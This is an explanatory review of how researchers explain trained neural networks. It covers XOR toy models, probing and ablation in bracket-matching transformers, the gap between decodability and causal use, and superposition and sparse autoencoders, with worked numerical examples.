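# Explaining the solutions neural networks learn: mechanistic and physical frameworks

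## What it means to explain a trained network

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, from a handful in a classroom example to billions in a language model. A training procedure uses examples to adjust these numbers until the function gives good answers. Developers design this procedure, but they almost never understand the mechanisms it produces, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025).

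Two lines of research try to explain trained networks. Mechanistic interpretability examines the parts of a trained network to find out how it computes its outputs. A separate body of theory uses ideas from physics and information theory to work out why training reaches the solution it does. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) likens interpretability to the biology of deep learning and the theory of training to its physics.

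### Weights, activations and training

A network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its weights, adds up the results along with a constant called a bias, and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function, commonly ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the unit's activation. After training, the weights stay fixed, but the activations depend on the input.

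A neural network with two hidden units can compute XOR, which means deciding whether two inputs, each −1 or +1, differ.

h₁ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), output = h₁ + h₂ − 1

For the inputs (−1, +1), h₁ is 2, h₂ is 0 and the output is +1, which stands for "different". When the inputs are equal, both activations are 0 and the output is −1, for "same". The network has nine adjustable numbers, including the biases, two of which are zero here.

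Training needs a score, called the loss, which averages the error over the n training examples:

L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

Here θ stands for all the weights and biases, f for the network, yᵢ for the correct answer to input xᵢ, and ℓ for the error on one example. Gradient descent repeatedly moves θ a small step downhill: θ_new = θ − η∇L(θ), where ∇L is the slope of the loss with respect to each weight and bias, and η is the step size. For example, a network with one weight w and output wx might be trained on a single example with x = 2 and correct answer 6. If w = 1, the squared error is 16 and its slope is −16. A step with η = 0.05 moves w to 1.8, and the error drops to 5.76. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the slope from a small random batch of examples at each step, which takes less computation than using them all. Different batches give slightly different slopes, so θ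 follows a jittery path.

The transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, adds a further piece. It keeps a running vector, or list of numbers, for each position in the text. Every layer reads this vector and adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the vector after layer ℓ as

h_ℓ = h₀ + Σ (Attnₖ + MLPₖ), summed over layers k = 1 to ℓ

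where h₀ encodes the input, the attention modules (Attn) carry information between positions, and the MLP blocks transform it at each position. This running sum is the residual stream. Because it is a sum, researchers can ask what each component contributed to it.

### Weights, function and procedure

The solution found by training can mean the weights, the function they compute, or the procedure by which they compute it. These are distinct even in the XOR network.

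Double the weights going into the first unit and halve the weight coming out:

h₁ = ReLU(2x₂ − 2x₁), output = ½h₁ + h₂ − 1

On the inputs (−1, +1), the activation h₁ is now 4 instead of 2, but the output is the same for every input because ReLU(2z) = 2·ReLU(z). Swapping the two units, along with their weights, also leaves the output unchanged. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) defines any such function-preserving change as a parameter symmetry. A layer of 100 units can be ordered in about 9 × 10¹⁵⁷ ways, and rescaling adds more symmetries.

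Now take a network that adds its inputs where the original subtracts them.

g₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), g₂ = ReLU(−x₁ − x₂), output = 1 − g₁ − g₂

The subtracting network and the adding network give the same answers on all four XOR inputs. At (0, 0), which is not one of the four, the subtracting network outputs −1 and the adding network outputs +1, so they are different functions over the whole plane. But if only the four inputs can ever occur, they are the same function computed by two procedures. The same ambiguity exists in logic, where *XOR_p A maximally intertwined p-classes problem used as a benchmark* (2018) gives two formulas for XOR with identical truth tables, one meaning "a without b, or b without a" and the other "a or b, but not both".

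Training produces both procedures. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, trained 1,000 two-unit networks on XOR from random starting weights. Of these, 296 reached a loss below 10⁻¹², and they fell into six types. Three types, covering 140 networks, depended on the difference of the inputs, and the other three, covering 156, depended on the sum.

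Theiss and colleagues compared networks by tabulating which inputs produce similar activations. In networks with spare units, two such tables could be almost uncorrelated even though the networks computed exactly the same function, because units whose contributions cancel or never reach the output can change the table without affecting the function. Under conditions stated in the paper, however, among the weight settings that compute the same function, those with the smallest weights all produce the same table. So what a researcher can conclude about the computation from activations depends partly on which settings training favours.

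### Why a complete record is not enough

Simon and colleagues point out that researchers can record every weight, activation and gradient in a network. They attribute the difficulty of explaining a network to its complexity, since it has so many parts and they interact nonlinearly.

A full record of the operations a network performs on an input is a kind of explanation. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls it the straightforward explanation, and the  record is a formal proof that this input yields this output. For (−1, +1) in the subtracting network, the steps are: 1 minus −1 is 2, ReLU keeps it, the other unit gives 0, the sum is 2, subtract 1, output 1. Every step is correct, but the record doesn't state that the network takes the absolute difference of its inputs, a description that covers all inputs and predicts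 what the network will do on new ones. A reader can spot this unaided in a network with nine numbers, but nobody can in one with billions.

On this view, a good explanation is a compressed description. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) gives the example of tic-tac-toe, which has 255,168 possible games but can be mastered with three rules. Lillicrap and Kording doubt that most trained networks can be compressed like this, because a network that recognises everyday objects has learned many arbitrary facts about the world (balloons are made of rubber or foil, clowns hold them), which can't be reduced to a few rules. They also answer the objection that physics describes a gas by temperature and pressure without tracking its atoms. Gas atoms, they argue, are interchangeable and retain little of their history, whereas each cell in a brain may be unique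 and shaped by its history over a lifetime. They advise studying how networks learn, since the learning rules fit on a few pages.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the opposite view the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. This unproven conjecture holds that people can understand the algorithms of networks that generalise, meaning networks that do well on data they were not trained on. Lillicrap and Kording's argument is strongest against a short account of everything a large network has learned, and much weaker against a short account of one narrow skill. They accept that compact models work where the world is simple.

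### What is represented, what is used, and why

Explaining a trained network involves answering three questions: what it represents, which of those representations it uses and how, and why training arrived at this solution rather than another that fits the data equally well. Decoding addresses the first question and intervention addresses the second. Neither helps much with the third, which the physical theories address.

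The usual decoding tool is a probe, a small model trained to predict a chosen variable from a network's activations. If the probe succeeds, the variable is decodable. In the subtracting XOR network, h₁ − h₂ equals x₂ − x₁, so a very simple probe can recover which input is larger. But the output doesn't depend on which input is larger, because it is computed only from h₁ + h₂, the size of the difference between the inputs.

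An intervention tests whether a network uses the information a probe finds. It changes or removes part of the network's activity and records the effect on the output. Exchanging the values of h₁ and h₂ makes the probe name the wrong input as larger but leaves the output unchanged. Setting h₁ to zero on the inputs (−1, +1) flips the output from "different" to "same". However, Barez and colleagues warn that an unchanged output does not prove that the network ignores the removed information, because it may use a second copy instead.

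Ayonrinde and Jaburi, adapting a proposal by the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, set three conditions for activations to represent a property: the activations must carry information about the property, the network must use that information, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property. The sum h₁ + h₂ meets all three as a representation of "the inputs differ". Setting h₁ to 2 when the inputs are equal makes the sum misrepresent them, and the network wrongly outputs "different". The activations also carry information about which input is larger, but this property meets neither of the other two conditions.

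A feature is a property that a network represents. Researchers often assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, where each unit's activation is one coordinate. In the XOR network, the direction (1, 1) represents the size of the difference and (1, −1) represents its sign. Large networks may store more features than they have dimensions by using overlapping directions, which is called superposition.

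A circuit is a set of network parts that together carry out an identified computation. Researchers test a proposed circuit by removing it, to see whether the behaviour it is meant to explain disappears, and by disabling everything else, to see whether that behaviour survives. Few circuits fully pass these tests, and Barez and colleagues report that a circuit typically accounts for 60–80% of the variation in the behaviour.

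Probing starts from a concept the researcher has already chosen, so it can miss anything the researcher didn't think to look for. Sharkey and colleagues contrast it with reverse engineering, which starts from the network. The researcher breaks the network into parts, proposes what each part does, and then tests the proposal. This is difficult because a network's obvious parts, such as single units, often respond to several unrelated things.

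### Entropy and mutual information

Information theory measures how much there is for a probe to find. The entropy of a variable is the average uncertainty about its value, in bits:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has an entropy of 0.47 bits, because a guess of "heads" is usually right. Mutual information measures how much learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another: I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains. Suppose a friend watches a fair coin and reports the result correctly 90% of the time. The report reduces the uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, so it carries 0.53 bits of information about the coin. If the friend were right only half the time, the report would carry no information about the coin.

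In the XOR network, the four equally likely inputs have 2 bits of entropy. The pair (h₁, h₂) takes one value half the time and two others a quarter of the time each, so it carries 1.5 bits about the input. One bit is the answer, and the remaining half-bit records which input is larger when they differ, which happens half the time. The adding network's activations also carry 1.5 bits about the input and 1 bit about the answer, so mutual information does not distinguish the two procedures.

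### Free energy and phase transitions

Physics has long dealt with systems that could settle into many different states, and melting ice is the simplest case. Molecules in ice sit at low energy in a rigid lattice. In liquid water their energy is higher, but they can arrange themselves in vastly more ways. Physical entropy, S, measures the number of arrangements on a logarithmic scale. Free energy sets the two against each other:

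F = E − TS

where E is the energy and T the temperature. The state with the lower free energy wins.

Melting 18 grams of ice at ordinary pressure takes about 6,010 joules and raises the entropy by about 22 joules per kelvin (the kelvin scale counts from absolute zero, with 0 °C at about 273). At 263 kelvin, or −10 °C, the temperature times the entropy increase is 22 × 263 = 5,786 joules, which is less than the energy needed for melting, so ice is favoured. At 283 kelvin it is 6,226 joules, so water is favoured. The two are equal at about 273 kelvin. A small, smooth change in temperature across that point produces a different kind of matter, and such a switch is called a phase transition.

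In *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, Huang and Deng (2026) treat loss as energy and the noise of SGD as temperature, and a broad region of low-loss weight settings has high entropy. For example, one region might have a single setting at loss 0.10, and another might have 100 settings at loss 0.12. If entropy is the logarithm of the number of settings, their free energies (loss minus temperature times entropy) are 0.10 and 0.12 − 4.6T. The single setting is favoured below a temperature of about 0.0043, and the larger group is favoured above it, despite fitting the data slightly worse. This kind of theory can therefore help explain why training reaches one solution rather than another, since more weight settings may produce it.

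Researchers disagree about how literally to take this. Huang and Deng caution that training need not settle into the kind of equilibrium that free energy describes, because the noise in SGD is stronger in some directions than in others and varies with the weights and the data. Whether a network changes as abruptly as a melting solid depends on the model. Rescaling is another problem, since doubling one set of weights and halving another, as in the XOR network, changes how steeply the loss rises around a setting of the weights without changing the function the network computes. A theory that explains solutions by the breadth of their surroundings therefore needs a measure of breadth that rescaling doesn't affect.

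## Bracket matching networks and variables that are decoded but not used

The two-unit XOR network carries information about which of its inputs is larger, although its output does not depend on that information. We can check this by hand in such a small network, but it is harder to establish whether trained networks also hold information they never use. This is easier to study on a task whose variables researchers can compute exactly, and bracket matching is a popular choice. Language models also have to close brackets when they write code, and researchers have studied a bracket circuit in the language model Pythia-1B.

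### The task and its variables

A Dyck language is the set of strings in which brackets of several types balance. For example, "[()]" belongs to it and "([)]" does not (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023, *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*). A program can check a string with a stack, a list that gives access only to its top item. The program puts each opening bracket on the stack. When it reaches a closing bracket, it removes the top bracket, which must be of the same type. The table shows this procedure for the string "([]{()})".

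| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket | ( | [ | ] | { | ( | ) | } | ) |
| Depth afterwards | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Top of the stack afterwards | ( | [ | ( | { | ( | { | ( | empty |
| Places back to the partner | – | – | 1 | – | – | 1 | 3 | 7 |

Depth is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. The next closing bracket must match the type on top of the stack, which depth alone does not determine. For example, "([" and "[(" both have depth 2, but the first needs "]" and the second needs ")". Distance can mean the number of places back to the matching bracket, as in the table. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, instead measure it along the tree of nested brackets, so the outer pair in "([{}])" is five places apart but has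 a distance of 2.

A transformer can solve the task with two attention layers. At each position, an attention layer computes a query vector, compares it with a key vector from every position up to that point, and turns the matches into weights that add up to 1. It then adds a weighted average of information from those positions to the residual stream. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) describes a hand-written solution in which the first layer weights all positions equally, averaging +1 for each opening bracket and −1 for each closing one. After six brackets of the example string the average is 2/6, which the MLP block converts into a code for depth 2. The second layer attends to the most recent opening bracket with depth 2. This is the "{" at position 4, because the "(" at position 5 has depth 3 and the "[" at position 2 is further back. A closing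 bracket at position 7 must therefore be "}".

This algorithm needs depth to find the partner. Once it has found the partner, it needs only the type.

### Fitting and scoring a linear probe

To fit a linear probe for depth, a researcher runs the network on many strings and records the activation vector aᵢ at each position together with the true depth zᵢ. The probe predicts w·aᵢ + b, and fitting chooses the weights w and the constant b that minimise

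Σ (w·aᵢ + b − zᵢ)² + λ‖w‖²

The second term, called a ridge penalty, keeps the weights small, and λ sets its strength. With λ = 0, the method is ordinary least squares. The researcher then scores the probe on data not used to fit it. If the variable is a category, such as a bracket type, the probe outputs a probability for each category, and its accuracy has to beat that of always guessing the most common category.

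Pearson correlation and R², two common scores for probes of numerical variables, can differ widely. Suppose the true depths are 5, 6 and 7 and the probe predicts 1, 2 and 3. The Pearson correlation, which measures whether the predictions rise and fall in line with the truth, is a perfect 1. R² compares the probe's squared errors with those from always guessing the average. The probe's squared errors add up to 48 and those from guessing 6 add up to 2, so R² is 1 − 48/2 = −23.

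A high score can also come from the probe's own learning. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested this on ELMo, a language model from 2018. They gave every word a random tag, the same one wherever the word appeared, so a probe could get the tags right only by memorising them. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The second probe was only 0.1 points better on the real task, and it could have memorised most of its answers.

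Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores selectivity. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can change which one looks best. Parts of speech were slightly easier to decode from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher in the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Barez and colleagues point out that a probe can also pick up something that only correlates with the target, such as word frequency when the target is part of speech. Measuring selectivity and checking for such correlates do not test whether the network uses what the probe finds.

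### Removing what the probe found

The usual test of use is to delete the probe's direction from the activations and run the rest of the network. If u is that direction, scaled to length 1, the new activation is

h′ = h − (h·u)u

Removing the component of h = (3, 4) along u = (1, 0) leaves (0, 4). If accuracy then drops, the network presumably needed something along u.

Removing one direction is often not enough, because other directions may carry the same information. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) therefore fitted a linear probe, removed its directions, and repeated the process on what was left until no linear probe did better than guessing the most common answer. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. They also restored the deleted property and retrained the network's final step, to see whether losing that property alone explained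 the drop in performance.

BERT is a language model that fills in missing words. Erasing its information about coarse parts of speech, such as noun and verb, meant removing 264 directions from its internal representations. This cut word prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while removing 264 random directions cut it only to 89.7%. A probe found the beginnings of phrases with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% from guessing, but erasing that information left word prediction accuracy at 94.2%, against 94.0% before. Across six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate with how much erasing the property reduced word prediction accuracy.

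Those figures come from runs in which BERT could see the word it was predicting. When the word was hidden, as it is in most of BERT's training, removing phrase-boundary information lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, slightly more than removing random directions did. Whether a variable appears unused can therefore depend on how it is tested.

### What the bracket networks use

Sharma and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer on strings with 20 bracket types and depths of up to 10. The residual streams had 16, 32 or 64 dimensions. When the matching opening bracket was at least 10 places back, the networks predicted the right type of closing bracket 98.2–100% of the time. Four more networks, trained on harder versions with up to 40 types and depths of up to 18, were right more than 99.8% of the time.

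The depth and distance probes used the residual stream after the second layer. In the 64-wide base network, the depth probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.67 with the true values and an R² of 0.44. For distance, the correlation was 0.35 and the R² was −0.17, so guessing the average would have been more accurate. Distance was therefore barely decodable, if at all. A probe identified the type on top of the stack every time. At closing brackets, the second layer's attention put about 98% or more of its weight on the correct opening bracket, compared with about 1.3% if the weight were spread evenly.

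Sharma and colleagues then removed the depth and distance directions from the residual stream, and separately blocked attention to the correct opening bracket. The depth and attention results below come from the harder versions, and the distance results come from the base network.

| Intervention | Change in accuracy (points) | Random control (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Remove depth directions | 0 | – |
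| Remove 2 distance directions | 0.0 | −19.7 |
| Remove 8 distance directions | −1.5 | −48.5 |
| Remove 16 distance directions | −31.6 | −62.5 |
| Remove 32 distance directions | −45.8 | −75.1 |
| Block attention to the partner | −96.7 | −1.4 |

They located the decisive step by activation patching, which means copying activations from one run of a network into another. They first changed the type of an opening bracket so that the network chose the wrong closing bracket, then copied in activations from the run on the original string, one place at a time. At the closing position, copying had no effect before the second layer's attention and fully restored the right answer after it. As Sharma and colleagues note, the architecture guarantees this full recovery, since everything that follows at that position depends only on the copied state. The lack of effect before the attention step is more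 informative, because it means the bracket's type had not yet reached the closing position.

These networks do use depth and distance. When Sharma and colleagues removed the probes' directions from the queries and keys of the second layer, the attention weight on the correct bracket fell by 0.78 to 0.89. This fits the hand-written algorithm, in which depth guides attention and is not used afterwards. An ablation after the second layer can't reveal this use, because attention has already retrieved the bracket type. The later ablation therefore supports only the claim that the final readout doesn't need the depth directions that the probe found.

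On strings of at least 128 brackets, the depth probe's correlation fell to 0.18 and its R² to −2.20. On strings that reached a depth of 8 or more, the correlation was 0.38. Attention to the top of the stack stayed nearly perfect, and the network's accuracy stayed above 99%. But Sharma and colleagues fitted the probes on strings of at most 64 brackets or a depth of at most 4, while the network's own training strings ran to 512 brackets. The long and deep strings therefore appear to have been new only to the probes. The results show that the depth probe is fragile, but they do not test how the network handles strings longer than any in its training.

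Sharma and colleagues also trained the same architecture on a natural-language task, choosing a verb that agrees with its subject when up to three distracting phrases separate them, as in "the key to the cabinets is". Accuracy was 99.2–99.4% regardless of the number of distractors. Blocking the attention link from subject to verb in the second layer reduced accuracy to chance in three of four networks. The fourth partly used its first layer and failed only when the link was blocked in both layers. A probe for the number of distractors failed on unfamiliar data, with an R² of −12.3, but they report no ablation of that variable. The experiment therefore replicates the attention result more convincingly than the claim about unused information.

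One of the extra bracket networks also used its first layer for matching, at similar accuracy. Wen and colleagues had found much more variety among transformers trained on strings with two bracket types, starting from different random weights. All reached at least 97% accuracy, but their attention patterns differed from each other almost as much as random patterns do, and most did not single out the top of the stack. Wen and colleagues also proved that a two-layer transformer can generate Dyck strings even if its attention is spread evenly over all positions. Sharma and colleagues' finding therefore applies to the solutions their training produced, and another network could match brackets just as well without the same link.

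### Influence where decoding is weak

The opposite mismatch also occurs. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a vision transformer that counted the black shapes in an image, from one to ten, with 100% accuracy. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and keeps a residual stream for each, plus one extra stream, the CLS token, from which it produces the answer.

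Huang and Chang ran a network on an image with two objects, A and B, and on a copy of the image without B. Object A looks the same in both, but copying its middle-layer activation from the two-object run into the one-object run changed the answer from 1 to 2. Information about the total had therefore reached A's patch, and later layers were using it, even though a linear probe on such patches still recovered the count poorly. In the last layers, the probe's accuracy passed 90%, but copying the patch no longer had any effect. The count could be decoded accurately from the CLS token from the middle layers onward, but copying that token changed the answer only near the end.

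The influence in the middle layers was also imprecise. With three objects in the source image and one in the target, copying the shared object's patch raised the answer to 2, never to 3. These patches may hold only a rough signal about the total, or the count may be spread over several patches, where a probe limited to one would miss it.

Okamoto and Sarti (2026), in *Encoded Early, Used Late*, looked for a similar gap in Llama-3.3-70B, a language model with 80 layers. They generated 28 conversations about planning research, in which the model played people at four levels of expertise, from high-school student to professor, without anyone stating their credentials. A probe for the partner's level was most accurate at layer 8 (79%, against 25% by chance), and its accuracy fell to near chance by layer 40.

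They then took two conversations that differed in the partner's expertise and added the difference in activations to one of the runs. When they added it at layer 8, where the attribute was easiest to read, only 1% of the expected change reached a probe at the last layer. At layer 36, 86% did.

This evidence is weaker than it appears from the figures. Okamoto and Sarti measured the effect with a probe at the last layer, where partner expertise is hard to decode, and a change made just before it has little network left to pass through. Patches in the later layers replaced about one in three of the model's five most likely next words. But the overall difference between the word probabilities with and without the patches was only on the order of 10⁻⁸, so it's unclear how much the model's behaviour changed.

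### Whether interventions close the gap

Following a probe with an intervention can show that a network uses the decoded variable. In the bracket matching network, blocking the bracket link ruined performance, while blocking a random connection barely mattered. The method is less conclusive when the intervention has no effect, because a test can miss something the network needs in several ways.

Deleting a probe's direction may leave the information in place. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) trained networks on three tasks, including reporting bracket depth. After Jiang removed a depth probe's direction from a transformer's first layer, a newly fitted probe was still 100% accurate. This can happen if a network stores a value y twice, as (y, y), and the probe uses only the first copy. The deletion then leaves (0, y), and both a new probe and the network can still recover y exactly from the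 second copy.

On the other tasks, parity (whether the number of 1s so far is odd) and combining permutations, deleting one direction lowered accuracy by at most 4.9%. Jiang then repeated the deletion until probe accuracy fell to chance or 100 directions were gone. In nine of ten combinations of task and network type, this removed 78–98% of the accuracy above chance, while random deletions of the same size removed at most 3.9%. The information had looked unused only because deleting one direction left some of it in place.

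Jiang also found a case that passed the stricter test. After Jiang deleted 23 directions in one parity network, a new linear probe had an accuracy of 51.4%, where chance is 50%, but the network still solved the task. This result rules out only information that a linear probe can find, so the network could still store parity in a nonlinear form.

Jiang trained networks to output depth, whereas Sharma and colleagues trained theirs to predict brackets, so the networks are not directly comparable. But Sharma and colleagues do not report refitting a probe after their deletions. The same doubt applies to *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026), which studied a small network that solves puzzles such as Sudoku by repeatedly revising an internal state. Probes decoded broken rules and other properties of the puzzle with about 90% accuracy, but removing the probes' directions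 did no more damage than removing random ones.

A probe can also point in a poor direction to begin with. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, traced this to a weakness of ordinary least squares. Along each principal direction of the activations (a set of perpendicular directions whose coordinates are uncorrelated), the probe's weight is

weight = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n)

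where n is the number of examples. Suppose one direction has variance 4 and covariance 1, and another has variance 0.0001 and covariance 0.001. Without a penalty, the weights are 0.25 and 10, so the probe points almost entirely along a direction in which the activations barely move. With λ/n = 0.1 they become about 0.24 and 0.01.

Emneby and colleagues tested the consequences in the language model Llama-2-7B, with probes for the birth year of famous people. They replaced the activation along a probe's direction with the value from a person born in another decade and checked whether the model's answer shifted toward that decade. The probe without a penalty fitted the data best, with an error of 0.067 against 0.251 for a ridge probe. But swapping along its direction left the model's squared error relative to the new person's decade at 13.7, the same as with no swap. Swapping along the ridge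 probe's direction reduced it to 7.1. They had chosen λ by this same test, and they recommend doing so.

This may explain why removing two probe directions from the bracket networks did not lower performance, while removing two random directions lowered it by almost 20 points. Removing a direction along which the activations hardly vary has little effect. Sharma and colleagues used light penalties, and when they tried stronger ones for depth, they checked only how well the probe decoded it.

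Even a direction that affects behaviour can combine features that strongly affect the output with features that have little effect. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, split a truthfulness probe for the language model Gemma-2-9B into features from a sparse autoencoder, which, unlike a probe, does not start from a chosen concept. Removing features that ranked highly for both the probe and their effect on the output changed 13–27% of the model's true-or-false answers. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%.

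Backup components can hide a real function. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that when researchers disable attention heads in language models, later parts partly compensate. They describe a similar effect in mice, where silencing a movement-planning area on one side of the brain disturbed its activity only briefly because the other side helped restore it. The activity did not recover when experimenters silenced both sides, a result that testing components one at a time would have missed.

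Damage experiments can also mislead. In zebra finches, suddenly silencing one song area immediately stops normal singing, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same area. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the sudden loss disrupting downstream circuits. Something similar can happen when an intervention creates activations that no input produces. In the subtracting XOR network, h₁ and h₂ are never both positive. Setting both to 2 makes the output 3, which means neither "same" nor "different", so the result doesn't show how the network handles real inputs. Emneby and colleagues warn that unnatural activations can also switch on pathways that are otherwise idle. They reduced the risk by copying in values from real inputs.

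It helps to check that an intervention works before interpreting its result. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) reports an attempt to steer a language model's answer by moving the model's activations along a direction taken from a probe. The method failed a check the researchers specified in advance, so they drew no conclusion about whether the model used the decoded answer.

Ablation can show that a component is necessary without showing what it does. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording made this point in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), where they applied the methods of neuroscience to a simulated MOS 6502, a chip found in early home computers and game consoles. They knew the chip's complete wiring and had it run three video games, including Donkey Kong. When they disabled transistors one at a time, some proved necessary for only one game. A researcher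 might call one of these a "Donkey Kong transistor", but it performs a simple electrical operation that is not specific to any game.

Hu and colleagues' remedy is to state what operation a component performs and derive predictions that a rival account would not make. For example, if the second layer of a bracket network fetches the type of the partner bracket, changing only the fetched type should make the network choose the closing bracket that matches the new type. If the change caused only general damage, we would expect the network to choose wrongly but could not predict which wrong bracket.

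## Sparse autoencoders and the search for features in activations

A probe can find only the variable a researcher fits it to, such as bracket depth. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to find the variables from the activations themselves. An SAE is a second network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers then try to work out what each direction stands for. The method is based on superposition, a theory about why single neurons are often hard to interpret. In October 2026, a researcher who had helped propose the theory argued that it was mostly wrong.

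### When features share a dimension

A polysemantic neuron responds to several seemingly unrelated things. The best-known example is a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Superposition would produce such neurons, since features stored in overlapping directions have to share neurons. But polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, as *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains. For example, two neurons can store one feature along (1, 1) and another along (1, −1). These directions are orthogonal, so the features don't overlap, but each neuron responds to both.

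Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied the effect in a network small enough to examine completely. Its input x is a list of feature values, each of which is usually zero and otherwise lies between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into a shorter list h and then tries to rebuild the original:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction that stores one feature. The loss is the average of Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

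The smallest case has two features and only one number to store them in. The network can use that number for one feature and always output the average for the other, or it can store both with opposite signs, as h = x₁ − x₂. If only one feature is active, ReLU recovers it exactly. If both are active, they partly cancel, and each output is too low by the smaller of the two values.

Suppose each feature is active with probability p, its active values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the two are equally important. The expected losses are

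- keep one feature: p/3 − p²/4
- store both: p²/3

When the features are always active (p = 1), dropping one gives a loss of 0.083 and storing both gives 0.333. At p = 0.1, dropping one gives 0.031 and storing both gives 0.003, which is about nine times lower. The two losses are equal at p = 4/7. If the second feature has only a fraction r of the first one's importance, they are equal at p = 4r/(2 + 5r). A second feature with a tenth of the first one's importance is worth storing only if p is below 0.16.

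Elhage and colleagues drew this as a phase diagram, with sparsity on one axis and the relative importance of the extra feature on the other. In one region the network ignores the extra feature, in another it uses the dimension for that feature alone, and in a third it represents both features in the same dimension. The best arrangement of weights changes abruptly at the boundaries between regions, as ice does at its melting point.

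### Five features in two dimensions

A network trained to represent five features in two dimensions stored only two of them, at right angles, when all five were always active. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, the network stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each feature was zero 90% of the time, it stored all five, and their directions formed a regular pentagon.

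Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72° apart and overlap by cos 72° = 0.31. The others are 144° apart, with an overlap of −0.81. If the directions have length 1 and only feature 1 is active, at a value of 1, the five readings before the bias and ReLU are

1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31

ReLU removes the negative readings. A bias of −0.31 removes the false readings for the two neighbours, but it also lowers the true reading to 0.69. Lengthening the vectors and scaling the bias to match can restore the true reading to 1, but a feature whose value is below 0.31 will read as zero whatever the length.

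A worse problem arises when two features are active at once. The directions of features 1 and 3 add up to 0.62 times the direction of feature 2. An input containing features 1 and 3 therefore produces the same activation as an input with a moderate amount of feature 2, and later layers process the two identically. These mix-ups are rare if each feature is active 5% of the time, because two or more are then active together in only about 2% of inputs. That share rises to 81% if each is active half the time.

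### Training a sparse autoencoder

An SAE tries to undo this packing. Its encoder turns an activation vector h into a long list of coefficients z, most of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc), ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The columns of W_dec are the dictionary of learned directions. In the standard form that Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, set out, training minimises the average of

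‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ |zⱼ|

The penalty is needed because a dictionary with more directions than dimensions can represent the same activation exactly in many ways. In the pentagon, the activation for feature 1 equals 1 times its own direction, or 1.62 times the sum of its two neighbours' directions. The coefficients add up to 1 in the first case and 3.24 in the second, so the penalty selects the correct representation. When features 1 and 3 are active together, however, it selects the wrong one, because 0.62 of feature 2 produces the same activation as one unit of each, with a smaller total. The method therefore depends on features rarely being active together, as superposition does. It also assumes that each feature is a direction, so a variable that the network stores along a curve may be split among many dictionary entries.

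Newer SAEs mostly limit the number of active features directly. TopK keeps the k largest coefficients for each input. BatchTopK keeps the largest coefficients across a batch, so each input has k active features only on average. JumpReLU learns a threshold and sets coefficients below it to zero. Matryoshka SAEs nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones and train each dictionary to reconstruct the activation on its own.

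Training an SAE needs no human labels. Korznikov and colleagues ran the language model Gemma-2-2B on 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text, recorded its residual stream at layer 12, and trained SAEs on the recordings by gradient descent. Each SAE had 73,728 features, or 32 for every dimension of the residual stream, and took about 12 hours to train on one graphics processor.

The features come without names, and there are too many to label by hand. Korznikov and colleagues gave a language model up to 15 passages that activated a feature most strongly and had it write a short description of what they had in common. They then gave another instance of the model only this description and 100 further passages, half of which activated the feature, and had it pick out the ones that did. Its accuracy was the description's score. Labelling involves judgement. On Neuronpedia, a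 public website for browsing features, an automatic labeller's notes alternate between two labels for one feature, "extra mile" and the broader idea of going out of one's way to help.

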